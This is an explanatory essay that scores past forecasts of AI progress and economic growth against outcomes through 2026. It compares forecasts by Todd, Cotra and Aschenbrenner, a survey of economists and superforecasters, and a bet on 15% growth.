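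Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting, underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

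| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
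| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about the two tests, so the typical forecaster missed by more. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

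Two mistakes explain many of Todd's errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also expected low scores to rise in a straight line. A score that goes from 2% to 4% has gained only two points, but three more doublings would take it to 32%.

Revenue forecasts have a more mixed record. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. That large gap equals less than three months of growth at Anthropic's recent rate of about tenfold a year. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

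Todd made five formal forecasts. Three of the outcomes fell within the stated range, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. Five is a small sample, and the forecasts aren't independent, because if AI improves faster than expected, test scores, time horizons and revenue will probably all exceed their forecasts.

### How the choice of questions changes the verdict

AI looks overhyped if judged only by famous predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions about AI". By early September it had settled five, and the only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

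Bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones, so a list of the best-known forecasts will include many that are too optimistic. Pass-or-fail grading also gives a prediction that comes true late the same grade as one that never does. The prediction about code, made by Anthropic's chief executive, came true at Anthropic less than a year late, with Claude writing over 90% of the company's code by September 2026. Most other companies are probably well behind.

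Three of the four misses concern AI taking over people's work, while most of Todd's questions concern tests and sales, so the two records are compatible. Models have improved faster than most forecasters expected but have replaced workers more slowly than some prominent people predicted.

Older tournaments show a similar split. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that error could be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews another tournament, in which participants underestimated AI progress and superforecasters underestimated it most.

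Superforecasters also seem to have underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter expected models to score at least 60% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. By Todd's figures, models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

### Was Cotra too cautious about time horizons?

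In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra went higher in case growth had sped up. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours.

METR estimated in November that agents' time horizon was roughly a 40-hour working week, which is between the two forecasts. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would have passed 24 hours in early September, about four months before the date in the first forecast. It would pass 100 hours in April 2027, more than three months after the date in the second. The first forecast was therefore too cautious, and the revised one was probably too high. Estimates of such long horizons are too rough to show which forecast was closer.

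Later forecasts may be harder to score because very long tasks can usually be split into smaller ones. Cotra points out that several people can divide up a month-long software project quite well, but can't usefully split the job of fixing one failing test. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size by splitting up the work. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months.

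### Aschenbrenner's predictions

Aschenbrenner's forecast of training compute has held up well. He started from growth of about 3.2 times a year, and the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Four years at that rate would multiply compute by 625, fairly close to the thousandfold increase that his best guess for the end of 2027 requires. The last year may be the hardest, because the supply of AI chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Aschenbrenner's forecast for algorithms is harder to score, because researchers can only infer efficiency from how well models perform.

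Aschenbrenner also expected electricity to become the main limit on American data centres. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which checks his predictions against events up to May 2026, counts this as a success. The wait for large gas turbines had reached six years, and Meta had ordered ten gas plants for its Hyperion data centre.

He correctly predicted several of the obstacles to agents that developers would remove. In June 2024 he imagined models using millions of tokens to think about a problem, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model within months. He also expected models to solve GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two. The best score rose from 60% at the time to 94% by May 2026.

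It is too early to judge his main prediction about agents, a drop-in remote worker by 2027. Agents can now use computers, keep notes between sessions and finish some week-long software tasks. But the best one still fails more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and none has met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. Progress in 2026 was fast enough that the prediction could still come true on time, at least for some kinds of office work.

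The economic predictions have barely been tested. Aschenbrenner expected economic value to jump once drop-in workers existed, and they don't yet. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, but most firms still used AI lightly in mid-2026. His forecast of explosive growth is even harder to test. Moll and Imas quote him as writing that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". This can hardly be proved wrong before the mid-2030s, and even then slower growth wouldn't strictly contradict it, because he wrote only that such growth "could" happen.

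Aschenbrenner's political forecasts were his least accurate. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds no sign of the government project he expected to absorb the leading AI companies by 2027 or 2028, or of the trillions he expected Congress to spend on it. It also counts looser chip export controls against him, though the US tightened its rules again in November. He did better at extending technical trends than at predicting what institutions would do. Economic growth depends on institutions as well as technology, because companies, regulators and hospitals have to decide how to use AI, so his success with compute is weak evidence for his growth forecast.

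### Fourteen forecasts of growth

It is too early to score most of the 14 forecasts collected in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), because they look ten years ahead or more. The forecasts were published between 2023 and 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds less than three percentage points a year to economic growth. In the other two it adds 18 and 30 points, and both forecasts come from models in which AI eventually does nearly all work.

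The agreement among the twelve forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because some are based on others. The Bank for International Settlements based its assumption about productivity on two of the other forecasts. Studies for the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's method to Europe. If his method leaves out something important, those studies probably do too.

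Epoch AI's model produces the highest number, 30% growth, with its standard settings. This is not quite a forecast, because the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, said he didn't personally expect that rate in the United States over the next ten years.

### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast economic growth, productivity, employment and inequality, both as they actually expected them to turn out and under three scenarios of AI progress by 2030.

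On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

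The table shows median forecasts of yearly US growth, averaged over five years.

| Group | 2025–2029, actual belief | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, actual belief | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The range of growth forecasts is much wider if AI progress is rapid. For the late 2040s, economists typically gave a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1% and the same chance of growth above 7%. AI experts put those limits at 2.3% and 9.3%. Economists also expected rapid progress to reduce the share of adults who work or look for work from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall.

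Economists gave slow adoption as the main reason for their modest forecasts. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

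Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and just two of the final 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled answers towards them. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this possible effect and note that their sample may lack people with the most extreme views about AI.

### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

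According to Karger and colleagues, Cunningham concluded that growth forecasts differ mainly because people expect different progress in AI, and much less because they disagree about economics. The survey results suggest the opposite. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 16% of the total variation in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, while disagreement about which scenario will happen accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

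Some of the 16% may still reflect disagreement about AI. In the rapid scenario, one economist might imagine excellent software and clumsy robots, while another might imagine robots that can build a house. The two findings also concern different people. The published forecasts that differ most from the rest assume almost complete automation. The survey suggests that most economists would not agree with those forecasts even if they came to expect much better AI.

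More recent evidence supports this. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of a separate panel surveyed in February 2026. The panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts.

### A bet on 15% growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet that will test part of this disagreement by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others are betting on fast growth. They win if inflation-adjusted US output per person in any quarter up to then is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. Otherwise Moll and his partner Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Ho.

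Measuring from the previous peak prevents a simple recovery from counting as growth. If output fell by 10% in a recession and then grew by 16%, it would be only 4.4% above its old peak. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

At odds of four to one, a bettor breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 20%. MacAskill presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll thinks it is lower, but the odds don't show by how much. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the bet a genuine disagreement and sides with Moll.

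A win for the fast-growth side would refute the view that such growth is nearly impossible this soon, but only if AI caused the growth, which the terms of the bet don't require. A win for Moll would settle less. He would win even if growth of 10% a year from 2028 to 2033 made Americans 77% richer, far more than most economists expect. He would also win if explosive growth began in 2034. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario, with total growth of 15.4%, would be a close call once population growth is subtracted.

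The bet would also have the same outcome whether growth was 2% or the 4% to 5% that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, a difference that would matter enormously to most people. An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders has the same limitation. Barnett wins if world output or energy use rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*.

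### Does success with AI forecasts carry over to growth?

People who expected rapid AI progress have been closer to the truth than most. But a growth forecast also needs an estimate of how much output rises when AI improves, and their recent successes don't test that estimate. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% to 94% between the end of 2025 and September 2026, but nobody has measured how much that improvement added to GDP. An equally fast rise on another test wouldn't necessarily show the effect on GDP either.

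If every economist in the survey became certain of the rapid scenario, their median forecast for the late 2040s would rise only from 2.5% to 3.5%. To forecast 15%, they would also have to change their minds about adoption, investment and the work that AI can't do.

The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth in the late 2040s looks low for the rapid scenario, in which AI and robots do most kinds of work as cheaply and reliably as people by 2030. It would mean that slow adoption or other obstacles were still holding back most of the benefit 15 years later. Electricity did take that long to spread, but factories had to be rebuilt around it, whereas firms can copy software almost immediately. No past economy has had such capable robots, so the forecast can't be tested against history.

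The lack of a large effect on GDP by 2026 doesn't favour either side, because both Todd and the sceptics expected it. In 2025 Todd thought there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but also expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while".

Adoption data may show whether the forecasts are accurate sooner than GDP will. In the survey, economists expected people to use generative AI in about 10% of working hours by 2030, up from an estimated 3.4% in 2024. On what appears to be the same measure, Todd gives 5.7% for the end of 2025. If the share keeps growing by about 70% a year, it will pass 10% in 2027, three years earlier than economists expected. Growth models are very sensitive to how much of the economy's work involves AI, so this would be a better reason to raise growth forecasts than another high score on an AI benchmark. Forecasters would still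 need to know how much time AI saves in those hours.
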